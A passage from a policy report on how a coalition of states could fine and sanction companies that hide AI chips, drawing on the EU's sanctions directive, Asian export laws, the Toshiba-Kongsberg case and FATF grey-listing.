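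The EU has also used market access to put pressure on countries with poor fisheries controls. By 2022 it had warned 27 countries and lifted 14 of the warnings after significant reforms, according to the European Court of Auditors. It went on to ban fish from the vessels of six countries. But about half of the 27 sold little or no fish to the EU, so trade was probably not the only reason for reform. Boats could also avoid a ban by registering in another country. A compute coalition should apply its exclusions to the people who control a company, so they can't return under a new name.

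Loss of export privileges matters most to a company that needs more chips, and little to one that already has enough or that planned to close after a single training run. The coalition could only send its findings to the exporting government and ask it to act.

Publishing the name of a company that hid chips may be the cheapest penalty to impose, and it could cost the company more than a moderate fine, since lenders in Malaysia are already wary of companies under US investigation. The regional body should publish only final decisions, because a mistaken accusation could do the same damage.

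### From a late report to deliberate concealment

At €40,000 a chip, a university that forgot to declare 200 chips would owe €8 million. The coalition therefore needs penalties that rise with the seriousness of the breach. The amounts below are illustrative. The fine for deliberate concealment is €60,000 a chip, above the €40,000 minimum, because that minimum depends on a guess about how likely detection is.

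| Breach | Fine per chip | Other consequences |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate report, up to 30 days late | None, only a warning | The owner cannot register new chips until it reports |
| Careless omission | €500 | Inspectors recount the site within six months |
| Concealment that the owner discloses within three months, before any query | €5,000 | The owner declares the chips and names their customers |
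| Deliberate concealment | €60,000 for each year | Authorities seal the chips and sell them if the company does not pay |
| Deliberate concealment with obstruction | €120,000 for each year | Authorities confiscate the chips, and members exclude the company for two years |

A repeat violation within three years would bring the next heavier penalty. The university would pay €100,000, while the operator in State B would owe €120 million for hiding its 2,000 chips for a year. If the operator could not pay, selling the chips might raise up to half of that amount.

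The rule for late reports follows the one in the emissions system. If a verifier has not approved a company's emissions report by 31 March, the company cannot transfer allowances until it has an approved report. A similar freeze on new chips would probably get a late report filed faster than a small fine would, and the company could end the freeze at once by reporting.

Obstruction needs a heavier penalty than concealment, or a company with something to hide would refuse to let inspectors in. The EU's fishing rules give more than twice as many penalty points for obstructing an inspector as for misreporting a catch. If a company destroyed the evidence, the authority could base the fine on the chips that were recorded as delivered to it but that nobody can find.

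The gap between €500 and €60,000 would make intent the main issue in most cases. Suppose the authority can prove intent only half the time. If caught, the operator in State B would then be fined either €120 million or €1 million, an average of €60.5 million. At a one-in-four chance of punishment, its expected loss would be about €15 million, so hiding the chips would be profitable again.

Under the EU fisheries rules, misreporting counts as serious if, for example, it affects at least 10% of the weight of the products concerned. A coalition could set a similar limit and presume concealment if a company has left out more than 500 chips, making up at least 10% of its holdings, for over 90 days. The operator in State B left out 2,000 of 12,000, or 17%, so it would have to show that this was a mistake. The university's 200 chips would still count as a careless omission unless the authority proved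 concealment. Some national courts may reject such a presumption, and the coalition would then need a higher fine for careless omissions.

### Disclosure and the decision to join

Heavy penalties can discourage a company from admitting that it broke the rules. The EU fisheries regulation lets authorities fine a cooperating offender less than the minimum, but it does not specify how much less. The right discount depends on what the company expects to lose by staying silent.

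Suppose the operator in State B has hidden its 2,000 chips for three months and gained €5 million. Staying silent for the rest of the year would bring in another €15 million but carry a one-in-four chance of a €120 million fine, or €30 million on average. The operator would therefore expect to lose €15 million by staying silent, so it should come forward if disclosure costs less than that. But disclosure must cost more than the €5 million already gained, or companies could profit by cheating for three months and then confessing. The ladder's charge of €5,000 a chip comes to €10 million, which meets both conditions. A 50% discount on the full fine would fail the first, because the company would still have to pay €60 million.

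Heavy fines can also keep honest companies away if they fear punishment by mistake. *The AI Regulator’s Dilemma*, a draft that the web forum LessWrong's automated filter rejected, gives a simple model of this problem. It is a weak source, but its algebra is easy to check. The fine must be large enough to make cheating unprofitable and small enough that honest companies still want to join:

gain from cheating ÷ (chance of punishing a cheat − chance of punishing an honest company) < fine < net benefit of joining ÷ chance of punishing an honest company.

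Suppose joining is worth €5 million a year to an honest company after compliance costs, and cheating would gain it another €20 million. If the authority punishes 25% of cheats and 1% of honest companies, the fine must be between about €83 million and €500 million. If it wrongly punishes 5% of honest companies, both limits become €100 million and no fine works.

In the model, one company makes a single decision, and every punishment is equally severe. The ladder would make many wrongful punishments milder, because an honest company with poor records would usually pay €500 a chip. Requiring clear and convincing evidence for a fine would also make wrongful punishments rarer.

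Badly designed reporting duties could still turn honest companies into offenders. The Fishing Daily's *Spain Leads Member States Warning Control Rules Risk Fleet Safety* reports that in January 2026 Spain and six other EU states warned that strict enforcement of new rules would produce unintentional offences, because crews on small boats could not always sort and estimate their catch as precisely as required. Europêche (2026), which represents the fishing industry, joined other trade bodies a week later in calling for urgent corrections. Chips are much easier to count than fish, but an operator may struggle to report thousands of repairs and replacements within two weeks. The coalition could run the reporting system for six months before it starts imposing fines.

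Better detection would let the coalition deter cheating with smaller fines. If the coalition raised the chance of punishment from 25% to 50%, the minimum fine for the operator in State B would fall from €80 million to €40 million. Doubling the inspection budget of about $4.5 million a year might not achieve that, because extra visits to declared sites would miss hidden buildings. The coalition should therefore spend part of the money on checking supply and power records.

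## Making penalties work under different legal systems

Under the hypothetical coalition's scale of fines, the operator in State B would owe €120 million, or €60,000 a chip, for deliberately hiding 2,000 chips for a year. Four governments could agree on that scale and still collect very different amounts, because each fine has to go through a country's own regulators and courts, and national laws differ on who can impose a fine, whether a company can commit a crime, and what counts as proof.

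### Where a common fine can fail

In many countries a regulator can fine a company on its own authority, and a court becomes involved only if the company appeals. In others, only a court can impose a large fine, usually after a criminal prosecution. The GDPR accommodates both systems. Denmark's legal system does not allow the GDPR's administrative fines, so the data protection authority reports a company to the police and a criminal court sets the fine. Estonia's authority can fine a company itself, but it has to use the procedure for misdemeanours (minor offences). The GDPR requires fines under both arrangements to have an effect equivalent to administrative fines elsewhere.

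That equivalence is hard to guarantee. Danish prosecutors asked for a fine of 1.5 million kroner against the furniture chain ILVA, which had kept data on former customers for too long. In 2021 the first court to hear the case set the fine at 100,000 kroner, partly because it counted only ILVA's turnover, not its corporate group's. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2025 that the group's turnover determines the maximum fine. If State B's criminal courts made the final decision on fines, they might likewise treat €60,000 a chip as only the prosecutor's request and impose less.

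A criminal court will also normally require proof beyond reasonable doubt, so the "clear and convincing" standard suggested earlier for coalition cases would be too low in State B. The treaty could make that standard a minimum and let criminal courts require more, but some cases that succeed in State A would then fail in State B. Suspects in criminal cases can stay silent, so a court may disregard answers that inspectors forced a site manager to give, which makes serial numbers and delivery papers safer evidence.

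In some legal systems, only individuals can commit crimes. Germany, for example, punishes companies through administrative fines instead. Other systems convict a company only if someone senior was involved, so a company could escape conviction if a warehouse manager relabelled crates without any director knowing.

Rules on intent cause a similar problem. The coalition's scale sets a fine of €500 per chip for a careless omission, but a state whose criminal law punishes only deliberate acts could not collect even that unless it could also impose administrative fines.

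Finally, a case may be too old to prosecute. If an operator hid chips in 2027 and inspectors found the evidence in 2031, a state with a five-year limitation period could still prosecute, but a state with a three-year period might not. Slow investigations make this worse. The WhatsApp inquiry took 33 months, which would use up nearly all of a three-year period if the period kept running during the investigation.

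### The EU's common offences

The EU has faced most of these differences when enforcing its sanctions. Member states adopt sanctions together, but national authorities punish the people and companies that break them. In its 2022 proposal for common rules, the European Commission counted 12 states that treated a violation only as a crime, 13 that could treat it as a crime or an administrative offence, and two that used only administrative penalties. The maximum fine for a company ranged from €133,000 to €37.5 million, depending on the state.

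The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/1226* (2024) requires member states to criminalize a common list of acts. The list includes trading in banned goods or moving them through the EU, breaking the conditions of a permit, and giving false information to hide who owns frozen assets. States must also punish people who incite or help with these offences. Denmark has an opt-out from this area of EU law, so the directive does not apply there.

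Most of the directive's offences require intent, but states must also punish serious negligence in the trade of military goods and dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. A trader who ignores obvious signs that a buyer is a front for someone else could be guilty without intending to break the law. The directive leaves the meaning of "serious negligence" largely to national law, so the same trader might be convicted in one country but not in another. The rule also depends on the EU's lists of controlled goods. A coalition that copied the rule would have to name the AI chips it covers and give examples of warning signs, such as a buyer who refuses to say where the servers will go.

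For individuals who trade in banned goods, the directive requires states to set a maximum prison term of at least five years if the goods are worth €100,000 or more, or if they are military or dual-use goods of any value. States may exempt violations worth less than €10,000, but they must add linked violations together, so a seller cannot qualify for the exemption by splitting one order into many. If AI chips sold for €30,000 each, one would exceed the €10,000 threshold and four would exceed the €100,000 threshold.

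A company is liable if someone in a leading position commits the offence for its benefit. It is also liable if poor supervision by someone in that position allowed a subordinate to commit the offence, which would cover the warehouse manager. States can use criminal or non-criminal fines, so Germany does not have to start convicting companies. The limitation period for the most serious offences must be at least five years, or three if certain steps in the case can interrupt or suspend it.

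The directive is more lenient towards failing to report something than towards lying about it. It requires a maximum company fine of at least 1% of turnover or €8 million for certain failures to report assets, but at least 5% or €40 million for most other offences, including giving false information about who owns frozen assets. An undeclared chip resembles a failure to report, and an €8 million maximum would come to €4,000 for each of the 2,000 chips in State B. A coalition whose inspections depend on honest declarations should put deliberate failure to declare chips in the higher category.

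These rules apply only to EU sanctions, so they would cover chips that a trader sent to a buyer under an EU embargo, but not every export that lacked a national licence.

### A share of turnover or a fixed sum

The directive lets each state set its maximum fine for companies as either a percentage of worldwide turnover or a fixed amount. The Commission had proposed only a percentage. According to the European Parliament's *Directive (EU) 2024/1226 of 24 April 2024*, a history of the law, national governments added the fixed-amount option during negotiations in June 2023. They also extended the deadline for passing national laws from six to 12 months.

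This choice makes a large difference to the intermediaries that buy and resell chips, which are often small. For the more serious offences, the lowest maximums that states may set are:

| Company's worldwide turnover | Maximum at 5% | Fixed maximum |
|---|---|---|
| €30 million | €1.5 million | €40 million |
| €800 million | €40 million | €40 million |
| €10 billion | €500 million | €40 million |

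An intermediary with a turnover of €30 million could therefore face a maximum fine of €1.5 million in one state and €40 million in its neighbour. A court is unlikely to impose the full €40 million, since that exceeds the company's annual turnover and judges must consider its finances. But €1.5 million may be less than the profit from one large shipment. A giant cloud company, unlike the intermediary, would prefer the state with the fixed sum.

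A company founded last month to buy chips poses another problem, because it has no turnover from the previous year. The directive allows states to make special rules for such cases but doesn't require them to.

A coalition could avoid most of this by setting the maximum at a fixed sum or a percentage of turnover, whichever is higher, as the EU does for providers of general-purpose AI models. It would still need a higher fixed sum, because at €60,000 a chip, a €40 million maximum covers only the first 666 chips. The simplest solution is for national law to set the maximum per chip as well.

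### Late and uneven national laws

Member states had until 20 May 2025 to write the directive into national law, a step known as transposition. Only Estonia and Finland had completed the process by then, according to European Pravda's *How EU is tightening penalties for violating sanctions against Russia* (2025), which draws on a study by a Ukrainian think tank. Lithuania, Latvia and Sweden passed their laws in time, but these took effect after the deadline. The Commission can take formal action, called an infringement procedure, against states that break EU law. It opened these procedures against 18 members on 24 July 2025, as Wahl (2025) reports in *Infringement Proceedings for Not Transposing Sanctions Directive*.

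The latest count, lawyer Michael O'Kane's *EU member state transposition of the EU sanctions criminalisation directive* (2026), reported in June 2026 that six procedures had closed, though it named only Germany, Cyprus, Portugal, Romania and Croatia. It counted nine as still open, including those for Italy, Czechia, Hungary and Malta, even though these countries had passed laws. That leaves at least three of the 18 original procedures unexplained, so about half, and possibly more, were still open more than a year after the deadline.

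Belgium, another of the 18, approved its law on 9 July 2026, and it took effect on 1 September. According to the law firm Clifford Chance's *EU sanctions compliance under scrutiny* (2026), individuals face prison terms of more than three and up to five years. Company fines range from €15,000 to €150 million, depending on the offence, but Belgium's statutory surcharge currently multiplies them by ten, making the highest possible fine €1.5 billion.

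That is a thousand times the €1.5 million the same small intermediary would face in a state that chose the 5% minimum. In the Commission's 2022 figures, the highest national maximum was about 280 times the lowest. The law firm White & Case's *EU establishes harmonized enforcement and penalties for sanctions violations* describes the maximums in some states as considerably too low, and the directive has raised the lowest ones. But because states can exceed the minimum by any amount, the gap for a small company may have grown.

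The maximums are also a poor guide to what courts will do, because the directive sets no minimum fines and leaves judges free to decide each case. European Pravda counts seven verdicts in the summer of 2025, with fines and confiscations totaling just over €9 million, an average of about €1.3 million per verdict. That average is far below €40 million, though seven cases are too few to show a pattern.

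To avoid similar delays, a coalition could require State B's penalty law to be in force before the exporting government clears the first batch of chips. If State B received its chips on joining and promised to pass the law within a year, it would have little reason to hurry.

### One re-export under six countries' laws

No directive binds the Asian states that handle most of the disputed chips. Their laws can be compared using a hypothetical trader who buys $10 million of AI chips and re-exports them to China without a licence.

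US penalties are the natural benchmark because most of the controls are American. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, a person who wilfully breaks the rules faces up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million for each violation. The Commerce Department can instead impose a civil penalty of up to twice the value of the transaction, here $20 million, without proving intent. It can also ban the trader from future exports. CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* (2026) reports that penalties are rising and that a pending bill could raise them further.

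In **Singapore**, the maximum penalty for a first conviction for exporting controlled goods without a permit is a fine of S$100,000 or three times the value of the goods, whichever is greater, and two years in prison, according to Singapore Customs' *Enforcement*. For this trader the fine could reach $30 million. But customs officials can settle an offence without a trial for up to S$10,000. They take some cases to court, and WorldECR's *Singapore fines company $1.1m for unlicensed drone exports* reports that Hydronav paid about S$1.13 million for two such offences and that the court also fined two of its staff.

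A chip that only the United States restricts may fall outside Singapore's *Strategic Goods (Control) Act 2002*, which covers goods that the government has listed and goods for use in weapons of mass destruction or the missiles that carry them. Chambers and Partners' *Singapore Fraud Prosecution Linked to Export Of Servers Allegedly Involving Nvidia Chips* (2025) notes that Singapore has no legal duty to enforce America's unilateral controls, although it can punish false statements made on its own territory.

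Prosecutors have taken that second route in Singapore's main AI server case. According to the Singapore Police Force's *Four Individuals Face Additional Charges And Four Companies Face Charges For Offences* (2026), three officers of the Aperia group conspired to tell Dell, Super Micro and Asus that an Aperia company would be the end user of the servers. A fourth person allegedly misled Super Micro on behalf of another company. The police announced charges of fraud, money laundering and other offences, but none under the export control act. Each fraud charge carries up to 20 years in prison, ten times the maximum for a first export offence. The police also barred the sale of a house worth about S$55 million.

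The case has since grown to five people and six companies, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026). The fifth person is the executive whom prosecutors charged in November 2026 over 917 servers. The charges remain unproven, and they depend on what the buyers told the suppliers. A trader who told the supplier the truth, or whose supplier never asked, could not face the same fraud charge.

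Malaysia added its permit for AI chips through a "catch-all" power, which covers goods not on its control list. According to the trade ministry's announcement, *Malaysia Regulates Trade of US AI Chips* (MITI, 2025), exporters must notify the ministry 30 days in advance if they know or reasonably suspect that someone will misuse the chips or use them for a restricted activity. The ministry then decides whether the shipment needs a permit. The law firm Baker McKenzie's *Malaysia introduces new export control directive for advanced AI chips* describes this power more narrowly, as covering possible links to weapons of mass destruction.

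A defence lawyer could therefore argue that the law does not cover selling chips to an ordinary Chinese AI company. Malaysia said in 2025 that it was considering putting the chips on its main control list. Listing them would make prosecution easier, because the state would not have to prove what the exporter suspected about the buyer. Since June 2022, Malaysian officials have also been able to accept a payment to settle some cases of exporting without a permit, without a conviction, if the public prosecutor agrees, according to Singapore Customs' *STA 2010 Regulatory Updates* (2022).

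Taiwan is changing its law. In June 2026, its government did not treat unauthorised exports of AI chips to China as a crime (Taipei Times, *Taiwan mulls curbs on AI chip exports to China*, 2026). Three months earlier, a campaigner, Lai Chung-chiang, had complained that three people accused of breaking the export rules would face only a fine. At the time, Taiwan restricted exports of high-end chips only to Iran, Iraq, North Korea, Sudan and Syria (Taipei Times, 2026).

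In October the economy minister said Taiwan would add AI servers and advanced chips to its export controls, partly to keep promises in a trade agreement with Washington. Smugglers would then face up to five years in prison, a fine of about $92,500 (about the price of three H100s), or both, according to Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan targets illicit AI server exports to China with five-year prison terms*. The ministry was still drafting the controls in early December, according to 蕃新聞's *臺灣研擬收緊先進晶片出口管制 伺服器供應鏈啟動合規評估* (2026).

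Thailand and Indonesia can fall back on customs law. Under Thailand's Customs Act of 2017, evading an export restriction can bring up to ten years in prison, a fine of up to 500,000 baht (roughly $15,000), or both, and the state confiscates the goods. Indonesia's customs law allows up to ten years in prison and a fine of up to 5 billion rupiah (roughly $300,000) for exporting goods without a customs declaration. Neither provision helps much if the trader declares the chips accurately and no local rule requires a licence.

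For $10 million of chips and a single offence, the main published maximums compare as follows:

| Law | Maximum fine | Maximum prison term |
|---|---|---|
| US, civil penalty | $20 million | None |
| US, criminal penalty | $1 million | 20 years |
| Singapore, export without a permit | $30 million | 2 years |
| Singapore, fraud | No limit stated | 20 years |
| Taiwan, planned controls | $92,500 | 5 years |
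| Thailand, evading a restriction | $15,000 | 10 years |
| Indonesia, undeclared export | $300,000 | 10 years |

The rows describe different offences, so a higher figure does not mean a country is stricter about AI chips. Singapore's $30 million fine does not apply if its control list omits the chip. A coalition should therefore agree on which acts are illegal before negotiating the size of penalties.

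Singapore's case also suggests that requiring every chip owner to sign a declaration to its national regulator would make prosecution easier. A false declaration would be made on that state's own territory, and most legal systems already punish false statements to officials. The prosecutor would not have to prove that a foreign export rule applied.

Renting out chips is harder to fit into these laws. Malaysia's *Strategic Trade Bill 2010* and Singapore's act both define the export of goods as physically taking them out of the country. Singapore's act also covers making technology available over a network, but it defines technology as information such as plans and software. Selling time on a chip that stays in Singapore or Malaysia would probably fall outside these definitions. The members would need a separate offence for supplying computing power to a forbidden customer.

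### Using evidence from another country

A prosecution may fail if the evidence is abroad, even when the offence is well drafted. Singapore began its server investigation after an anonymous tip and charged the first three men in February 2025. The court later adjourned their case because police needed to review new documents and wait for replies from overseas, according to The Standard's *Singapore case against three on AI chip fraud charges adjourned*. AsiaOne reports that Singapore also asked for information about Super Micro, one of the American suppliers. Prosecutors were still adding defendants 21 months after the first charges.

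States usually exchange evidence for trials through mutual legal assistance, in which one government formally asks another to question a witness or obtain documents. ASEAN's members have a treaty for this, but it covers criminal matters, so a regulator preparing an administrative fine may not be able to use it. If State A fines companies through its regulator and State B through its criminal courts, State B could request evidence from State A under such a treaty, but State A might have no right to request it from State B. The coalition's treaty should cover both administrative and criminal cases.

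A court may still reject evidence after receiving it. A judge in State B might reject photographs from State A because inspectors there entered the building without a warrant, or refuse to rely on a report unless its author testified. The EU's rules for its Public Prosecutor's Office, which prosecutes fraud against the EU budget, include a useful clause that bars courts from excluding evidence merely because it was gathered in another member state or under that state's law. Courts can still exclude evidence that would make the trial unfair.

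A coalition could adopt the same clause and make its inspectors' reports equal in court to those of national inspectors. The inspectors would have to appear as witnesses, by video if necessary. When they expect a criminal trial in State B, they should also get a judge's approval before a search in State A, even if State A's law does not require it. This takes a few hours and removes one of the defence's better arguments.

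### What national courts would have to accept

**Minimum rules** are the least intrusive remedy. Each member keeps its own courts and procedures but creates the same offences, makes companies liable and sets penalties no lower than an agreed level. If the treaty regulates only maximum fines, as the EU directive does, judges can still impose small ones. Adding a minimum fine per chip would limit their discretion, and constitutional courts may object that the penalty is disproportionate in an unusual case. Members could let judges, like regulators, go below the minimum if they give written reasons.

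**Equivalence** suits a state like Denmark that cannot give its regulator the power to fine. The EU's cybersecurity law, *The NIS 2 Directive* (2022), provides that in such a state the regulator starts the case and a court imposes the fine, with an effect equivalent to an administrative fine. Under the coalition's rules, courts would have to start from the coalition's scale rather than their usual fines for business offences. The regional body could check this each year by comparing the average fine per hidden chip across states. If State A averaged €45,000 and State B €15,000 for similar cases, State B's system would not be equivalent, regardless of its statute.

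**Mutual recognition** deals with companies that keep their money in another state. The company that hid 7,000 chips in State A would owe €420 million for one year. State A could seize the chips and sell them, but at half the original price of €30,000 per chip, it would raise only €105 million. State B, where the company has its headquarters, would have to collect the other €315 million.

The EU has had a system for collecting fines across borders since 2005. A state sends its final fine to the state where the offender has property, income or a registered office, and that state collects it as if its own authorities had imposed it. The collecting state can refuse only on limited grounds, such as an earlier judgment for the same act. It must collect a company's fine even if its own law does not recognise corporate crime. It normally keeps the money, which would give State B's treasury a reason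 to pursue a company that its economy ministry might prefer to protect.

Southeast Asia has no comparable regional system. Courts in Singapore and Malaysia follow the common-law rule against enforcing another country's penalties, so their parliaments would have to create an exception. Judges would then have to enforce a foreign fine without retrying the case. They will probably do so only if the company had a fair hearing and a right of appeal in the country that imposed the fine, so the treaty should guarantee both.

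**Penalties in licences and contracts** depend less on foreign courts. A data centre's operating licence could require accurate declarations and let the regulator suspend operations at part of the site for a serious breach. The EU directive already suggests permit withdrawal as one penalty for companies. The courts would have to let a suspension take effect during an appeal, as with seals on suspect servers.

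Under the *Enforcement Rules of the Foreign Trade Act* (2023) from Taiwan's Ministry of Economic Affairs, an exporter that loses its trading rights can normally still complete certain shipments within a month, for example if it already has a permit or has received payment. That is fair to customers who ordered ordinary goods, but a smuggler could use the month to ship its remaining chips. A coalition should word its suspensions to exclude AI chips from any such grace period.

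A contract could require the operator to pay the regional body a set sum for each undeclared chip. If the operator refused to pay, the regional body could take the operator to arbitration. Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia all belong to the New York Convention, which requires their courts to enforce foreign arbitration awards, with few exceptions. An arbitration award could therefore be easier to enforce abroad than a fine.

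But courts distrust contract terms that are meant to punish. Singapore's courts enforce an agreed sum only if it is a genuine estimate of the loss, and Thai judges can reduce a sum that is disproportionately high. The regional body could probably justify charging for extra inspections and an investigation, but it would struggle to show that each hidden chip had cost it €60,000. Contracts that bar Chinese customers may also expose operators to retaliation. 蕃新聞 reports that China introduced new rules against foreign sanctions in April 2026, and that a Taiwanese economist warned of greater legal risks for Taiwan's engineers working in Shanghai.

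A deposit would avoid some of these problems. The operator in State B could provide a bank guarantee of €2,000 for each of its 10,000 declared chips, or €20 million, as a condition of its licence. If the lead authority fined it €120 million, the bank would pay €20 million on demand, without waiting for a foreign court to recognise the fine. State B's courts would only have to allow the payment, and the coalition could pursue the remaining €100 million through mutual recognition.

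## When a member state does not enforce the rules

Even with a bank guarantee, the coalition would need State B's regulator to open a case against the operator and State B's authorities to collect most of the €120 million fine. Suppose that six months after inspectors found the 2,000 hidden chips, State B has done neither. The other members need to know why before they respond, because extra staff would help an overworked regulator but make little difference if the government is protecting the company.

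### Unable, unwilling or refusing

State B may lack the people, skills or legal powers to enforce the rules. It may have all of these but choose not to use them, perhaps because the operator is a large investor. Or its government may openly refuse, for example by barring inspectors. Open refusal is easy to recognise, but the first two cases can look alike from outside, because a reluctant government will usually blame a shortage of staff.

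| Evidence | Lack of capacity | Lack of will | Open refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress of cases | Slow against every company | Slow mainly against large or well-connected companies | None |
| Response to an offer of help | Accepts, and results improve | Accepts or delays, and little changes | Rejects it |
| Records | Patchy but open | Missing for particular companies | Closed to inspectors |

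Case records are probably the most useful evidence of whether a member state is enforcing the rules. Suppose State B's regulator finished 12 of its 20 cases against small operators last year but none of its five against the largest. If it had the same 60% chance of finishing each large case, it would finish none of the five only about 1% of the time (0.4^5). Large cases are harder, so the regional body should also check how many of their own large cases the regulators in States A and C finished.

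### CoCom's rules and the sale that broke them

The main precedent for allies dealing with lax members is the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom. The United States and its allies founded it in 1949 to keep militarily useful technology from the Soviet Union and other communist states. By the 1980s its 16 members were Japan and every NATO country except Iceland.

In *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident*, Wrubel (1989) describes CoCom as a gentlemen's agreement without a treaty. Members agreed unanimously on lists of restricted goods, then issued their own licences and punished their own companies. CoCom could not penalise a member that ignored the lists. It had about a dozen permanent staff and a budget of roughly $500,000 a year.

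Some members of CoCom, the Cold War export-control group, evaded its rules. In 1976 an American company applied to sell ten metal-forming presses to the Soviet Union. US officials refused, then relented because similar presses were available from France. CoCom still rejected the sale, because France had sold its presses without asking the other members and had never admitted it. The US government tended to overlook such evasions for fear of breaking up the group.

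In 1980 a Soviet trade organisation sought machines that could cut quieter submarine propellers, because a spy ring had told Moscow that the US Navy could track its submarines by their noise. CoCom banned sales to the Soviet bloc of milling machines with more than two axes of movement. *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (King's College London, 2014) describes how the Japanese company Toshiba Machine sold four nine-axis machines anyway, for $17.4 million. The company told Japan's trade ministry that they were a simpler model for a civilian site. Kongsberg, a state-owned Norwegian arms maker, supplied the computer controls and gave Norway's trade ministry a similar story. In 1983 Toshiba Machine sold four five-axis machines for another $10.7 million.

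Weak enforcement elsewhere may have contributed to Toshiba's decision. According to Time's *Beware of Machines in Disguise*, the company's own inquiry found that it had refused a similar Soviet offer in the mid-1970s and then watched in frustration as a rival apparently took the business.

*The Toshiba Case*, a CIA officer's account from 1990, shows how slowly the Japanese government responded. The government denied the first American allegations in 1986 and relied on information from Toshiba to reject fuller evidence that December. It denied involvement again in early 1987, when Norway began a serious investigation. Japan opened its own inquiry only after American newspapers began reporting the story, and admitted the violation between May and July.

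Governments failed to enforce the rules in different ways. Norway had only six export licensing officials, Wrubel reports, while the US Commerce Department's licensing office had 488. Japan's denials look more like a lack of will, since its government relied for months on the suspect's account. Other governments came close to refusing to cooperate. Norwegian police found that French, British, Italian and West German firms had sold the Soviet Union 140 milling machines with Kongsberg controls over ten years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Illegal Sales to Soviets Probed by Norway*. All the countries involved except West Germany ignored the police's requests for help. Officials at Norway's own trade ministry had destroyed important files on the sales.

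### Penalties at home and from Washington

Japan barred Toshiba Machine from trading with 14 Soviet bloc countries for a year. King's College London estimates that this trade was worth more than $100 million. In March 1988 a Tokyo court fined the company only 2 million yen, about $15,700, and gave two executives suspended prison sentences, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba Unit, 2 Executives Guilty in Export Case*. The convictions covered only later deliveries of parts and software, because prosecutors had missed the three-year time limit for charges over the machines themselves.

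Norway closed the Kongsberg subsidiary that had made the deal and charged its sales manager with giving false information. A two-year time limit ruled out further charges under Norway's export law. Three Kongsberg officials eventually faced charges.

Japan then hired more licensing staff and raised the maximum prison term from three years to five, which also extended the time limit for prosecution to five years. Norway's government proposed a ten-year limit, penalties for negligence and random checks on companies. CoCom's members agreed in July 1987 to improve licensing and enforcement.

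The US Congress wanted to punish the companies itself. The Reagan administration opposed mandatory sanctions in *Department of State Position Papers on Mandatory Trade Sanctions* (1987), which the Office of Management and Budget circulated. The administration argued that sanctions would invite retaliation and discourage cooperation, because allies that had just reformed their systems would see their companies punished anyway.

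Congress passed the sanctions in August 1988. For three years the United States banned imports from Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading subsidiary, and barred federal agencies from buying from them or their parent companies. The presidential order allowed exceptions (CustomsMobile, *Statutory Notes and Related Subsidiaries*). Bown (2023) explains in *The Return of Export Controls* that a complete ban would have cut the US military off from products such as Kongsberg's Penguin missiles.

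Japan's parliament passed the country's main reform on 4 September 1987, almost a year before the sanctions, so the sanctions cannot have caused it. The threat of sanctions may have helped, since both houses of Congress had voted for some version of them by that July.

### What the case did and did not prove

Nobody has established how much damage the sale did. King's College London cites estimates from $1 billion to $100 billion. US officials gave conflicting accounts of whether Soviet propellers became quieter before or after the machines arrived, and Toshiba claimed that the Soviet Union already had similar French equipment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba*. One reason to be wary of the highest figures is the CIA officer's recollection that many people in the Defense Department used the intelligence to argue for more submarine spending.

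The lesson is also open to dispute. Supporters of sanctions can point out that Japan denied everything in private, then reformed within months once Congress was angry. But Bown argues that the 1988 law created a new risk for CoCom, because harsher penalties for breaking rules made members less likely to agree to new ones. Since CoCom needed unanimity, any member could block an addition to its lists. His argument was never properly tested, because the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991 and CoCom's members disbanded it in 1994.

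A compute coalition could run into the same problem. If State B expected severe penalties for failing to inspect small sites, it would have a reason to vote against extending the rules to those sites. Members should therefore agree on what operators must report before negotiating penalties for governments. They should also let a majority of members update the technical rules.

### The EU takes its members to court

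CoCom had no procedure for dealing with a member that broke its rules. The EU has a detailed one, which the European Commission is already using against states that were late in adopting the sanctions directive. An infringement procedure has up to five stages:

1. The Commission sends a letter of formal notice, and the state usually has two months to reply.
2. If the reply is unsatisfactory, the Commission issues a reasoned opinion, which explains the breach and usually allows another two months to correct it.
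3. The Commission can then take the state to the Court of Justice.
4. If the court finds a breach, the state must comply with the judgment.
5. If it does not, the Commission can return to court and ask for a lump sum, a regular penalty until the state complies, or both.

When a state has not reported any national law putting a directive into effect, the court can order it to pay in the first judgment. The accused state has no vote at any stage.

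Governments settle most cases before they reach court, but contested ones usually take years. The European Commission sent formal notices over a directive protecting whistleblowers in January 2022, and the EU Court of Justice ordered five states to pay in March 2025, including €34 million from Germany. The Commission opened a case against Hungary over asylum rules in December 2015, won its first judgment five years later and obtained a financial penalty only in June 2024. Hungary owed €200 million plus €1 million for each day of delay. When it did not pay, the Commission deducted the money from EU funds due to the country.

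A compute coalition could copy the deduction if it distributed money or controlled some other benefit, but it would have to act faster. The whistleblower case took three years, and in that time the 2,000 hidden chips in State B could finish seven training runs of 10^25 operations.

The procedure also works better against missing laws than against weak enforcement. The Commission can easily show that a state has passed no law, but it needs evidence from many individual cases to show that a regulator has the right law and rarely uses it.

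### Peer review and public listing

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing, directly assesses how well national systems work. Together with nine regional bodies, it reviews more than 200 countries and territories. One of these bodies, the Asia/Pacific Group, covers Southeast Asia.

Specialists from other countries read the country's laws, visit for about two weeks and interview regulators, police and banks. They grade the country on 40 recommendations and on 11 measures of effectiveness, such as whether the authorities confiscate criminals' money. The members then discuss the report, and the country cannot change its grades unless they agree.

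A country with poor results normally has at least a year to improve. If it fails to, the FATF can put it on a public "grey list" and agree an action plan with its government. The country leaves the list after completing the plan and passing another visit. The Philippines, for instance, was on the list from June 2021 to February 2025. The FATF puts the most serious cases on a separate "black list" and asks its members to apply stronger measures to them.

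Grey-listing carries no fine, but investors react to it. *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021), an International Monetary Fund study, estimates that it reduces capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of GDP. *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, an Inter-American Development Bank study, uses data on banking transactions, capital flows and currency trading, and estimates a much smaller fall in banking and capital inflows, of 1.3% to 2.6% of quarterly GDP. For a country that produces €400 billion a year, or €100 billion a quarter, that is €1.3 billion to €2.6 billion each quarter.

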